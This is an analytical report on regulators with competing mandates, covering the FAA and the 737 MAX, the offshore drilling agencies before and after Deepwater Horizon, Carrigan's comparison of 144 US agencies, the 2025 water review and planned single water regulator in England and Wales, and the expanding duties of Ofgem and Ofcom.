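The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to promote civil aviation as well as make it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people aboard, and critics said the FAA had been too lenient with the fast-growing airline. That October Congress passed a law with a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate", which made safety and security the highest priorities in air commerce.

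The section changed less than its heading suggested. Biber quotes the law as it stood in 2000, which still required the FAA's head to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics". The legislators who negotiated the final text said they did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions, but wanted to address a public perception that promotion might conflict with safety.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down after a false reading from a single sensor. In September 2020 the House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient. Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf did much of the certification work. The Committee also found that FAA managers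 had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging. An international panel of aviation regulators had concluded in 2019 that FAA staff did not adequately understand MCAS, partly because they had received information about it in fragments.

The old duty to promote aviation is at best a partial explanation, since Congress had ranked it below safety 22 years before the first crash. The FAA was also under pressure from Congress, which had repeatedly encouraged it to delegate work to manufacturers, most recently in a law signed less than four weeks before the first crash. The staff time that delegation saved was easy to measure, but it was much harder to notice that the agency was also losing some of its detailed knowledge of aircraft designs.

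However, under delegation, American airlines had by 2018 gone more than nine years without a major fatal crash. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary defended the certification system in January 2020. Later that year, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf.

The law on commercial space flight still contains a dual mandate. The FAA licenses launches and must protect the public from them, while the same law requires the government to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" private launches. Since 2004 Congress has also barred the FAA from making most rules to protect the people on board, and in 2024 it extended the bar to January 2028. Congress chose this restriction openly, so that a young industry could experiment while carrying passengers who accept the risk.

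The conflict is more serious for people beneath a rocket's path, who have not agreed to the risk. In January 2025 a SpaceX Starship broke up on a test flight, and airliners over the Caribbean diverted to avoid the debris. The FAA ordered an investigation but allowed the next flight before the investigation had closed, and that Starship broke up too. The FAA's rules allow flights to resume during an investigation if the agency finds that the public is safe, so this does not show that its duty to promote launches affected the decision. But the dual mandate makes it harder for the FAA to convince outsiders that it considered only public safety.

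### Offshore drilling

From 1982, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, regulated the safety of their drilling, and collected the government's share of oil and gas revenue from land and sea. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil. The national commission on the spill wrote that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). The commission also thought MMS lacked resources, technical expertise and adequate regulations.

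Ken Salazar, then Interior Secretary, said the agency's missions conflicted, and he divided them. By October 2011, one bureau handled leasing, another handled safety, and a third office collected the revenue.

Carrigan argues that critics exaggerated the conflict between revenue and safety. MMS based its revenue collectors in Colorado, with their own managers and computer systems, so a Gulf inspector had little reason to think about royalties. Approving wells more readily would not have brought the regulators more money either. Critics objected that Congress let MMS spend some lease income on its own budget, but that income came from rents on leases that were not yet producing oil, and Congress fixed the amount in advance.

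The best-known scandal also concerned the revenue side. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general described employees who took gifts from energy companies, steered contracts to favoured clients, and used drugs and had sex with the companies' staff (Associated Press, *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies*, 2026). A later report did implicate safety inspectors, finding that staff in the Lake Charles office in Louisiana had accepted meals, sports tickets and hunting trips until 2007. One employee said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms and had grown up in the same towns, ties that a reorganisation in Washington would not have changed.

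Congress itself seems to have had a multitask problem. Its hearings on MMS dealt mostly with revenue, and funding shifted toward it too. Between 1983 and 1997 the revenue division grew from 466 to 691 staff while the offshore division shrank from almost 1,100 to 853, and the budget for offshore regulation fell by 24% after inflation. Auditors can calculate unpaid royalties but can't calculate the losses from a blowout that hasn't happened. Budgets can't be the whole explanation, though, because spending on offshore regulation rose by 28% over the twelve years before the spill.

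Leasing and safety conflicted more seriously. MMS placed both in its offshore division, and Carrigan accepts that this allowed the division to favour drilling over safety when politicians and the public wanted more oil. The government had combined the two because, before 1982, two Interior agencies had divided the leasing and oversight of offshore drilling and had coordinated badly. Goals can conflict even when the work behind them overlaps. Officials who lease a stretch of seabed, for example, learn things about its geology that safety engineers need to know. Coordination was also poor within MMS, where investigations in 2007 and 2008 found that the offshore division was not passing on production data that the revenue auditors needed.

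If the Drone Authority were split into two agencies with 50 units of staff time each, safety output would rise from 4.5 back to 7.1, because nobody could move the safety staff to licensing. But if the safety agency had to spend 30 of its 50 units getting information from the other agency and settling disputes with it, only 20 would be left for safety and the gain would disappear.

The Interior Department has undone part of Salazar's reform. In July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order joining the leasing and safety bureaus in a new Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Revenue collection stays separate, according to Mondaq's *Coming Full Circle* (2026). Department officials say the merger will improve coordination and reduce duplication, and they promise that existing requirements will remain in full effect (Interior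 Department, *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*). The offshore industry's trade association told the Associated Press that two overlapping agencies can cause inconsistencies and delays.

Democrats in Congress have asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to investigate the reorganization. According to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, an article released by Rep. Huffman's office, they fear losing the "firewall" between development and safety. They also question a proposal to cut the two bureaus' staff by 20% while adding critical mineral leasing to their work.

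Carrigan's research offers support for both sides of the debate over the merger. The two bureaus' tasks need coordination, but in an interview with Policy Perspectives, *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018), he discussed the need to resist reorganising an agency after a disaster. The merger reunites leasing and safety, where he found that political pressure favoured drilling. It keeps the revenue function separate, though he thought that function did little harm to safety. The Interior Department has also proposed loosening a 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic and says the proposal is consistent with the merger order. The proposal is in tension with the department's promise about existing requirements. It is too early to know whether the merger itself has made drilling more or less safe.

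### A comparison of 144 agencies

Famous failures cannot show whether agencies with two purposes usually do worse, because agencies that cope don't prompt inquiries. Carrigan therefore compared 144 US federal agencies. The White House budget office had rated 1,062 government programmes between 2002 and 2008, and part of each rating scored how well the programme achieved its goals, from 0 to 100. Carrigan averaged these scores for each agency, giving more weight to programmes with more funding. He counted an agency as multiple-purpose if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one programme of another kind. This definition is much broader than a dual mandate, since it includes an agency that regulates one industry and gives research grants to another.

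| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and another purpose | 38 | 47.9 |

The multiple-purpose agencies scored about 9 points lower than the other two groups combined. A gap that large would appear less than 2% of the time if the groups performed equally well. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for agencies' funding and political leanings, and also when he compared agencies within the same department. Most other mixtures of programmes made no clear difference, so the lower scores don't seem to come merely from having several things to do.

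One result fits the multitask model badly. These agencies' regulatory programmes scored slightly higher on average (49.0) than their other programmes (48.2). They should have scored lower if the agencies were neglecting regulation in favour of more visible work. A general loss of effort, as in the model of Dewatripont and his co-authors, would explain this better than a shift of effort from one goal to another.

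Confusion about goals is another possible cause. In staff surveys, 29% of employees at the multiple-purpose agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere. Allowing for this difference reduced the gap in scores by only 14%. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) argues instead that agencies with more programmes perform worse largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same targets. MMS did this when it sought oil companies as leaseholders and also policed them.

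The numbers need some caution, partly because only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate. A comparison at one point in time can't establish cause, and legislators may tend to combine functions where the work is already difficult. The equal scores for regulatory and other programmes offer the least reassurance, because the budget office's examiners could rate only what they could observe. A safety programme may score well until a disaster if its work deteriorates in ways that nobody notices beforehand.

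Carrigan concludes that combining functions tends to hurt performance but that dividing them can sometimes be worse. The Federal Reserve may be an example. In 2010 its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, told Congress that the Fed's expertise made it uniquely suited to overseeing large banks. Supporters added that supervising banks gave the Fed information it needed to set monetary policy and to lend in a crisis. Critics replied that the Fed might go easy on struggling banks to hide its own mistakes in monetary policy. Congress left bank supervision with the Fed but created the post of vice chairman to oversee that work.

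### The cost of delay

A regulator whose only duty is safety may give too little weight to the harm that delay causes. As with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and new medicines, the harm from a bad approval is easier to see than the harm from a slow one. If the Drone Authority takes an extra year to approve a drone that could have carried medicine to an island, the patients who suffer may never connect their illness with the Authority. Congress gave the FDA a duty to make sure that drugs are safe and effective and a duty to review them promptly. Biber treats this as a typical conflict between goals, but delay would still harm patients if the duty of promptness were removed.

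The Drone Authority's figures can support this objection too. If the public values a unit of licensing as much as a unit of safety, the Authority produces 10 units of value with safety as its only goal, 14.1 with an even split and 13.4 with the 20/80 split. Safety alone does better than the 20/80 split only if the public values a unit of safety more than about 1.6 times as much as a unit of licensing. These figures overstate the benefit of adding the second goal, because a real safety agency would still issue some licences. The public might well accept the 20/80 split for parcel drones, but a safety weight far above 1.6 seems reasonable for a technology that could kill thousands of people in one accident.

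There is a similar dispute over nuclear power. Trump argued in his 2025 order that the NRC had tried to protect Americans from remote risks without proper regard for the drawbacks of such caution. He noted that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Such caution does have drawbacks, since a country that builds fewer reactors may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people every year. But slow licensing was only part of the problem. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where both reactors are, the NRC took about four years to grant the licences, and the first reactor then took more than eleven years to enter service.

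A legislature can make a regulator take delay seriously without making it responsible for an industry's growth. It can set a decision deadline that the regulator may extend for a stated safety reason, tell the regulator to count the lives a product might save, or rank speed below safety in the statute. A duty to promote, by contrast, favours more activity even where nobody is waiting for a decision. The ADVANCE Act is mainly about unnecessary delay and restriction, while the space-launch statute includes an explicit duty to promote.

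## How did water regulation in England and Wales come to be rebuilt?

In 1989 the British government sold the ten public water authorities of England and Wales to private investors. The authorities had supplied water, treated sewage and policed pollution in the rivers that received the sewage, so in effect they regulated themselves. Parliament gave the new companies three regulators. Ofwat, the economic regulator, controlled prices because each company had a monopoly in its region. The National Rivers Authority decided how much water the companies could take from rivers and what they could put back. The Drinking Water Inspectorate (DWI), a small unit inside a government department, checked that tap water was safe.

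This settlement ended a conflict of interest, but it left two regulators setting standards that cost money and a third deciding how much customers would pay. In 1996 the Rivers Authority became part of the Environment Agency (EA), which also regulates waste and industrial pollution and manages flood defences. Natural Resources Wales took over the EA's work in Wales in 2013.

By 2024 sewage spills, rising bills and the financial troubles of Thames Water, the largest water company, had made the water system deeply unpopular. The UK and Welsh governments asked Sir Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review it. In the Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025), he concluded that water regulation had lost public trust and proposed merging the regulators.

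### Ofwat's growing list of duties

Under its original statute, Ofwat's first duty was to ensure that water companies carried out their functions and could finance them. Protecting customers came second. In 2003 Parliament made protecting consumers' interests a primary duty as well, and in 2014 it added another, to secure the long-term resilience of water and sewerage services against pressures such as drought and population growth. The government extended the cross-sector Growth Duty to Ofwat in 2024, and the Water (Special Measures) Act 2025 required it to have regard to climate change and environmental targets. By then Ofwat had five general duties towards the water industry, plus others on matters such as the environment and recreation.

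Ofwat's duties can conflict, even though each addition is easy to defend on its own. When a company asks for money to replace an old sewer, the resilience duty favours replacing it now, while the duty to consumers may favour waiting. The Independent Water Commission thought the lack of a clear ranking made it hard to know which duty should take priority in a given case. It contrasted Ofwat with the Financial Conduct Authority, which has a short list of main objectives and a single secondary one.

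Ministers sent Ofwat a policy statement before each five-yearly price review, but, as the water companies complained, these statements did not rank its priorities. In the Independent Water Commission's *Summary Report*, Cunliffe relayed a further complaint that the statements applied only to Ofwat. Ministers could guide the EA separately, but no single document ranked priorities for both regulators.

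Ofwat also changed its own methods in its 2014 price review, introducing financial rewards and penalties for companies' performance, partly to stop them from cutting costs by letting service or rivers deteriorate. At first it made only two measures compulsory for every company, leakage and customer service. Later reviews covered many more, with larger sums at stake. Water UK, the companies' trade body, objected that a company could now lose money under Ofwat's scheme for pollution that the EA was already punishing. Ofwat had good reason to care about pollution, but by penalising it, Ofwat had moved into the EA's remit.

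The DWI also took on the cyber security of water infrastructure and oversight of companies' emergency planning. In 2025 it had the equivalent of 58 full-time staff for England and Wales.

### Low bills or new pipes

Ofwat's main tool is the price review, in which it limits the revenue each company may collect over five years. The method is based on a formula the economist Stephen Littlechild devised for British Telecom in 1983. The regulator fixes prices in advance, so a company that cuts costs keeps the savings until the next review, much as it would in a competitive market.

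Most of the conflict between low bills and investment comes from how customers pay for long-lived assets. Suppose a company serves one million households and has a "regulatory capital value" of £1 billion, which is roughly the past investment that customers have not yet paid off. Ofwat allows a 4% return on that sum for lenders and shareholders, and it lets the company recover 4% of the sum itself each year. The company also spends £100 million a year. Customers pay half of this immediately, and the other half is added to the capital value. Ignoring tax and inflation, the bill works out as follows.

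| Part of the bill | Total | Per household |
|---|---|---|
| 4% return on £1 billion | £40 million | £40 |
| Recovery of 4% of £1 billion | £40 million | £40 |
| Half of this year's spending | £50 million | £50 |
| Yearly bill | £130 million | £130 |

Now the company's engineers want to replace old pipes for an extra £100 million. If the whole cost joins the capital value, it adds £4 million in returns and £4 million in recovery, or £8 to each household's next yearly bill. Postponing the work avoids that increase, and customers may not notice for years because most of the old pipes will last a little longer. Ofwat could instead offset the increase by cutting the allowed return from 4% to 3%, which would save each household about £10. But if the return is too low, investors will put their money elsewhere.

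Ofwat had to strike this balance every five years, and Parliament never voted on the result. The 2014 price review cut average bills by about 5% before inflation, and the 2019 review cut them by about 12%. Low interest rates in those years made finance cheaper, so some of the savings did not require less investment. Still, the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee concluded in 2023 that Ofwat had put low bills ahead of investment.

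Ofwat's method for setting allowances may have added to the problem. It based allowances for running and maintaining the network mainly on companies' past spending and on comparisons between them. Such comparisons are useful for identifying one wasteful company, but if every company has been replacing its pipes too slowly, they make slow replacement look normal.

From 2014 Ofwat also let companies move money between day-to-day spending and new investment. It wanted to end a bias towards "pouring concrete", since construction added to the capital value on which companies earned a return, whereas a cheaper operational fix did not. This made it harder to tell whether a company had spent customers' money on what Ofwat intended.

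The 2024 review instead allowed large increases in spending and bills. Companies will invest £104 billion over five years, and bills will rise by a projected 36% between 2025 and 2030, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government unveils shift towards public control of vital utilities*. Five companies asked the Competition and Markets Authority, which hears such appeals, for still more. The size of the increase suggests that earlier reviews had put off some of the cost, although new environmental requirements also contributed. In Wales, spending on environmental improvements rose from £234 million in one five-year period to £1.7 billion in the next.

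### Duplication, a gap and badly managed trade-offs

The Independent Water Commission received more than 50,000 responses to its call for evidence. Of those who rated the regulatory framework's performance, 93% called it poor or very poor. Because respondents chose to take part, this figure reflects their anger rather than public opinion as a whole. Much of the evidence about duplication also came from companies and investors, who would benefit from fewer regulators.

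In the best-known example, Water UK told the Commission that companies had to send more than 30 reports a year on storm overflows to Ofwat, the EA and the environment department, Defra, many on slightly different templates. England has over 14,000 of these overflows, which are outlets that release untreated sewage and rainwater when sewers are full. The EA regulates each outlet through a permit, and Ofwat has duties concerning the sewer network behind it.

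As a result, the two regulators ran separate wastewater investigations at the same time. Some investors and companies said the investigations applied different standards, and some critics spoke of "double jeopardy". But a second investigator can be useful when the first is slow. Between the Commission's report and January 2026, Ofwat closed cases against three companies and secured more than £95 million in enforcement commitments.

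Some of the criticism came from the regulators. Philip Duffy, the EA's chief executive, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that he was surprised to find so little exchange of information and intelligence. The Commission also heard praise for a joint programme in which Ofwat, the EA and the DWI plan large water-supply schemes such as reservoirs, though the programme excludes smaller projects and wastewater.

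The evidence of a gap is stronger because it is based on work by the National Audit Office. Nobody had complete information on the condition of the pipes, pumps and treatment works. The EA inspected them only for compliance with environmental permits. The DWI could act on the maintenance of drinking-water systems, and Ofwat collected data on assets that had failed. A sewer that was wearing out but had not yet leaked might therefore concern no regulator. Ofwat also did not routinely inspect projects to check that companies had built what customers had paid for. In the 2024 review it began attaching conditions that return the money if a company does not build a project.

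The order in which the regulators worked led to poor trade-offs between costs and benefits. The environmental regulators decided what companies had to achieve, looking mainly at the benefits. Ofwat examined the costs afterwards, when it was too late to suggest a cheaper way to get the same result. The EA told the Commission that companies could have offered a choice of options for 2,700 projects in the 2024 review but did so for only 22% of them. More than £15 billion went to projects that nobody had properly evaluated, or that the law required regardless of what an evaluation showed.

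That figure partly supports changing the law rather than the regulators. If a statute orders a company to upgrade a treatment works by a certain date, a merged regulator must enforce the order just as two separate ones would.

### A single regulator with more discretion

Cunliffe proposed that England should have one water regulator, combining Ofwat, the DWI and the water functions of the EA and of Natural England, which advises on wildlife and protected sites. Wales would get its own economic regulation, probably within Natural Resources Wales. The Independent Water Commission expected two main gains. One board would answer for the results, and one set of staff would consider a project's costs and benefits together. Teams assigned to particular companies would get to know them, so the regulator would rely less on industry-wide statistics.

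The regulators believed closer cooperation could solve the problems without a full merger. Some suggested a statutory committee above them to coordinate planning and monitoring. The Commission thought this would add another body to an already crowded system. It did set out a fallback, in which the regulators would have a legal duty to cooperate and form joint teams for monitoring and enforcement. It acknowledged that its preference for a merger involved "a large measure of judgement".

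The main precedent for the reform was Ofcom, the communications regulator, which Britain formed from five older bodies in 2003. That merger took three years and two Acts of Parliament and cost at least £80 million. Staff costs fell by 8% in 2004–05, excluding redundancy payments. Ofcom's history shows that a merger is feasible, but not whether it improves performance, because nobody can observe how the five bodies would have performed if they had stayed apart.

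A merger would also create new boundaries. The EA would keep its flood work, although heavy rain causes both floods and sewage spills, and two organisations would have to apply the same permitting regulations. Britain set up the EA in 1996 partly to bring the regulation of air, land and water together, and the new plan takes water out again. The Commission accepted that a government whose priority was the natural environment as a whole might organise regulation differently.

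Alongside the merger, Cunliffe recommended "constrained discretion", meaning more freedom for the regulator to choose how to reach its statutory goals, within limits. It has three parts:

- Parliament would write into law a set of principles that the regulator may weigh when it makes decisions.
- Legislators would make existing statutes less prescriptive about methods.
- The law would set criteria for when the regulator may depart from a specific requirement.

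At present, the EA must treat a new reservoir, for example, as a body of water that has to reach "good" ecological status by a deadline. The cost of the necessary treatment could make the project unviable, and the company might build a desalination plant instead, which carries its own environmental risks. With more discretion, the regulator could accept a lower standard in the reservoir because it would prevent too much water being taken from nearby rivers. The regulator could also let a company pay farmers to keep phosphorus out of a river instead of building equipment to remove the same amount from sewage. The EA tried a version of this but ended the trial in April 2025 after finding it complex to run through permits.

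Under the proposal, the regulator could not use its discretion to weaken long-term environmental goals, some exceptions would be temporary, and it would have to report on how it had used them. Even so, giving up fixed rules would make the regulator harder to challenge. Outsiders can see when a regulator has missed a firm deadline and go to court, as an anglers' group, the Pickering Fishery Association, did over plans for its river, but it is much harder to prove that officials weighed six principles badly.

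The Commission's examples of principles include water supply, nature, economic growth, net zero and consumers' interests, but it does not rank them, which risks repeating the fault it found in Ofwat's duties. The Commission's answer is a National Water Strategy, in which ministers would explain how to handle trade-offs. The strategy would look at least 25 years ahead and be reviewed every five years. This will work only if ministers make choices they have so far tended to avoid.

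### How much was the structure to blame?

Littlechild, whose formula underlies the price review, has objected that a merger would enlarge the problem without improving regulation. The objection has some force, because if Ofwat's economic models are poor, moving them into a bigger organisation will not fix them. Also, when Ofwat and the EA disagree about a treatment works, outsiders can compare their positions, whereas a single regulator may settle the same dispute in private.

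Dieter Helm, an Oxford economist, has criticised the Commission for what it left unaddressed. He has long argued that Ofwat allowed owners to borrow heavily against the companies' assets and take the money out. The government wrote off the industry's debts at privatisation, yet by 2023 the companies owed more than £60 billion. Borrowing makes sense for pipes that will serve several generations, but it is harder to justify when it pays for dividends and leaves a company too weak to cope with higher interest rates or a large repair bill. Thames Water's debt roughly tripled between 2006 and 2017, under owners led by the Australian bank Macquarie. It is now about £20 billion, and more than a quarter of what customers pay goes towards it, according to *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*, a press release from the Liberal Democrats, an opposition party.

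Ofwat's part in this had little to do with sharing regulation with the Environment Agency. It calculated fair returns for an imaginary company with moderate debt, and for many years it largely left actual borrowing to the owners. It also lacked some powers. Until Parliament changed the law in 2021, a company could refuse a new licence condition and force Ofwat to refer the matter to the competition authority. The Independent Water Commission addressed some of these concerns by recommending that the regulator be able to block unsuitable new owners and hold senior managers to account. But the government had ruled out nationalisation before the review began, so the commission was choosing among ways to regulate private companies.

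Ministers' choices mattered too. The government cut its grant to the EA for environmental protection by more than half during the 2010s. Environmental groups told the Commission that budget cuts had left gaps in river monitoring, and the regulators sometimes reused old data because they had no new measurements. In December 2024 the Office for Environmental Protection, a statutory watchdog, found that Defra, the EA and Ofwat had all failed to comply with the law on storm overflows. This suggests that divided authority alone does not explain the failures, since all three bodies had responsibilities for the overflows and none carried them out properly.

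Comparing the companies helps to separate the causes. In the EA's ratings for 2025, which the Liberal Democrats cite, Severn Trent received the maximum four stars, while Thames, Southern, South West and Yorkshire received one each. All five answer to the same regulators under the same laws, so much of the difference must come from management, finance or the networks they inherited. The regulatory structure could still explain why the industry as a whole did badly. It received 16 stars out of a possible 36, the lowest total since the ratings began in 2011.

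The second comparison is between drinking water and sewage. In the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Reforming the water sector* (2026), MPs called drinking water one of the few parts of the system that works relatively well. The same indebted companies handle both drinking water and sewage, so debt cannot fully explain the pollution. The Drinking Water Inspectorate has a narrow job, and recovering its costs from charges protected it from the cuts that hit the Environment Agency. Its task may also be easier, because the standards are largely scientific and people quickly notice when their tap water looks or tastes wrong.

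The Drinking Water Inspectorate's record supports the case for single-mission regulators, but the merger would absorb the inspectorate. To protect its work, Cunliffe recommended that the Chief Inspector of Drinking Water control its staff and that the new board be unable to overrule the inspector on technical grounds. If the government follows that advice, the inspectorate will remain partly independent within the single regulator.

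### From White Paper to delayed bill

The government accepted the idea of a single regulator on the day Cunliffe reported. Its White Paper of January 2026 proposed abolishing Ofwat and setting up the new body, with dedicated teams for each company and more flexibility within "guardrails", according to Mondaq's *Water Sector Reforms*. Ofwat welcomed the plan. The changes need an Act of Parliament, and The Independent's *Water companies face biggest overhaul in a generation as new regulator unveiled* reported that Ofwat was unlikely to close before 2027.

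Ministers promised a bill in 2026 but had not published one by 2 December. The water minister, Emma Hardy, told Parliament in November that the government would introduce it in 2027 (Hardy (2026), in *Regional water councils*). So in late 2026 Ofwat, the EA and the DWI still have the powers and boundaries that Cunliffe criticised.

MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee tentatively supported the merger and asked for the new framework to be in place by 2030. They worried about regulatory capture, since the new supervisor would work closely with companies, and called for strict recruitment rules and open decision-making. They also expected new friction inside the merged body. The trade union Unison fears the loss of specialist staff and says environmental protection could weaken if some functions are left outside the new regulator (Morning Star's *New water ‘super-regulator’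 must retain specialist roles, Unison says*).

The plan has meanwhile grown more complicated. Cunliffe recommended regional water authorities that could set objectives and direct funding. Ministers have asked mayors and council leaders to start eight regional water councils before the bill arrives, and the councils will share £1 million this year. The Liberal Democrats call these councils "powerless talking shops", though mayors are to receive new powers under the bill. CCW, the consumer body for water, will become a Water Watchdog that can challenge the regulator as well as the companies. Ofwat and the DWI would disappear, but companies would still deal with many public bodies.

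Ministers are also becoming more directly involved. The Environment Secretary has set out expectations for the next price review, a step her department, Defra, called "unprecedented" in *Communities to get a stronger say over billions of pounds*. The bill will remove limits of 1% to 3% on the government's shareholdings in the large English companies, according to Defra's *Pathway to stronger public control of the water industry revealed*. In November the Cabinet Office announced that ministers would move powers from arm's-length public bodies to government departments.

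Elected ministers can fairly claim a say over an essential service that has lost the public's trust. But Cunliffe thought investors' confidence depended on the economic regulator's independence from government. He also suggested that the new regulator might become the kind of arm's-length body whose powers ministers now want to take back.

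## How did Britain's other economic regulators acquire new goals?

Parliament added to Ofwat's duties one Act at a time. It did the same to Ofgem, the energy regulator, and also changed the legal meaning of the consumer interest that Ofgem exists to protect. Ofcom, the communications regulator, received new industries to oversee. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has had the same single duty since its creation, but ministers redirected it in 2025 with a policy statement and a new chair.

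### From price caps to net zero

When the government privatised gas in 1986 and electricity a few years later, it gave each industry its own regulator, Ofgas and Offer. Both used Stephen Littlechild's RPI-X price formula, in which RPI is a measure of inflation and X is the efficiency gain the regulator expects each year. With inflation at 5% and X at 2%, a company could raise its prices by 3%. Littlechild, who ran Offer until 1998, saw regulation as "holding the fort" until competition came. Oxera's *Regulating for investment and growth* (2026) recounts that he and others expected to drop British Telecom's price controls after about five years. Ofcom still regulates some of the company's network products more than 40 years later.

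The Labour government elected in 1997 reviewed the utilities amid anger about executives' pay and complaints that the benefits of privatisation had not reached households and industry evenly. Bolt (2014), in *UK experience of utility regulation since 2003 and outlook*, recalls that ministers quietly dropped the idea of giving every regulator the same duties. The Utilities Act 2000 dealt mainly with energy and merged Offer and Ofgas into Ofgem, whose principal objective was to protect consumers, where appropriate by promoting competition. Ofgem also had to consider pensioners, disabled people, rural residents and people on low incomes, and to have regard to ministers' guidance on social and environmental policy.

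Later Acts kept Ofgem's principal objective of protecting consumers' interests but broadened it. In 2010 Parliament declared that those interests include secure supplies and lower greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 it replaced the emissions wording with a reference to the Climate Change Act. Transport and Energy's *Ofgem welcomes proposed legal mandate on 2050 net zero* (2023) described this change as a specific net zero mandate. Ofgem now protects consumers partly by helping ministers meet the 2050 net zero target, under which Britain must emit no more greenhouse gas than it removes from the atmosphere.

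Ofgem's primary duties have roughly tripled since 2000 by the government's count, according to *Ofgem Review Final Report*, an analysis by the law firm CMS. The trade body Energy UK (2025) complained that it was often unclear whether Ofgem was making policy, regulating or carrying out the government's objectives.

### Who pays for the networks

In December 2025 Ofgem decided how much the gas networks and the high-voltage electricity network could spend between 2026 and 2031. The companies had proposed £33 billion. Ofgem provisionally allowed £24 billion, according to *Household energy bills to rise after watchdog approves £28bn investment* (Williams, 2025), and then settled on £28.1 billion. techUK's *Ofgem greenlights £28.1bn of grid investment through RIIO-3* reports that £17.8 billion of this will go to gas and £10.3 billion to electricity. Ofgem expects the total to reach £90 billion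 by 2031 as it approves more projects.

Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Investor Call* (2025) forecast that network charges per household would be £108 higher in 2031 than in 2025–26, with savings of about £80. When the grid cannot carry all the power from Scottish wind farms, the system operator pays some of them to switch off and pays other power stations to replace them. New lines reduce those payments.

| Change in a household's yearly bill by 2031 | Gas networks | Electricity network | Total |
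|---|---|---|---|
| Network charges | +£48 | +£60 | +£108 |
| Savings from a better grid | none | about −£80 | about −£80 |
| Net effect | +£48 | about −£20 | about +£28 |

For electricity, the same investment eventually serves both low bills and net zero, although households start paying for a line before it saves them anything. The savings are also less certain than the charges because they depend on companies finishing the work on time. Gas accounts for most of the net increase, as the environmental think tank E3G (2025) said of the overall rise, but electricity charges rise by more before savings are subtracted.

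The choice is harder for gas. Old iron mains can leak and explode, so companies must replace them, but many homes will have to stop burning gas if Britain is to reach net zero. Suppose a gas network needs £40 million a year to pay off its pipes. A million households would pay £40 each, but if 600,000 of them switched to electric heating, the rest would pay £100 each. Many of those still using gas would be tenants or people who cannot afford a heat pump.

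Ofgem could protect future customers by recovering more of the cost now, while there are many customers to share it. That would raise bills for everyone today, including households already struggling to pay. Recovering the cost now would protect future consumers and recovering it later would protect current ones, and both policies are compatible with net zero. The statute requires Ofgem to consider both groups but does not specify how much one should pay for the other.

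### Should Ofgem carry out climate policy?

Littlechild (2025) argues in *Regulate for the people, not just the government* that economic regulation has become essentially a means of carrying out government policy. He objects that the law now defines customers' interests as the achievement of that policy, which is a fair criticism of the net zero wording. He also claims that regulators may promote competition only after exhausting every alternative. That overstates the 2010 Act, which only requires Ofgem to consider whether another approach would protect consumers better.

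His practical objection is that long-term plans for net zero will soon be out of date. Cheaper solar panels and batteries may make local networks more important than national ones, and customers may refuse to accept the cost or the pylons. He proposes adopting the American practice of negotiated settlements. Each network company would agree a plan, including prices, with customer groups, environmental groups and local authorities, and Ofgem would decide only the points they could not agree on. The parties could then revise the plan whenever circumstances changed, without waiting for the next price review.

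This might work well for a local network, where the people negotiating would pay most of the cost and receive most of the benefit. It suits a national transmission line less well, because a county halfway between a Scottish wind farm and an English city gets the pylons but little of the benefit, so its representatives have good reason to refuse. Future customers cannot negotiate at all. According to CMS, the government also argues that Ofgem's focus on consumers led to short-term decisions about bills that delayed necessary investment and cost more later.

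Net zero seems to need national planning, because investors won't build wind farms without some confidence that the grid will reach them. But planning the grid doesn't require a regulator to decide how fast households should pay for it. Cadent Gas, a network company, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that ministers should be involved in, and accountable for, energy decisions that significantly affect who pays. Bolt similarly thinks that politicians will inevitably influence what network companies must achieve, but that they should do so openly and leave the rest to regulators.

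### Ofcom's new industries

Ofcom began in 2003 by regulating telecoms, broadcasting and the radio spectrum. Parliament added postal services in 2011, and Ofcom took over regulation of the BBC in 2017. The Online Safety Act 2023 then made it responsible for regulating how social networks, search engines and many other services deal with illegal content and protect children. More than 100,000 services may fall under the Act, many of them small or based abroad.

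Ofcom employed roughly 1,000 people in 2020 and roughly 1,500 five years later, with online safety accounting for much of the growth. Ofcom estimated that preparing for and running the online safety regime would cost £169 million by March 2025. It charges each industry separately, so telecoms companies' fees do not pay for online safety. This should protect telecoms work from the kind of staffing squeeze that the Drone Authority's safety inspectors faced, but Ofcom's board and senior managers still have to divide their time among all its responsibilities.

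Ofcom may have had good reason to pay less attention to telecoms. Its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, said in evidence for the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Time is money* (2026) that Ofcom had often been right to step back as competition in telecoms grew.

Ofcom's duties also have a clearer order than Ofgem's. Patricia Hodgson, a former Ofcom chair, told the same committee in its earlier inquiry that the interests of consumers and citizens came first, followed by many secondary objectives and matters to consider. She found this order helpful when making difficult decisions, though she left Ofcom before it took on online safety.

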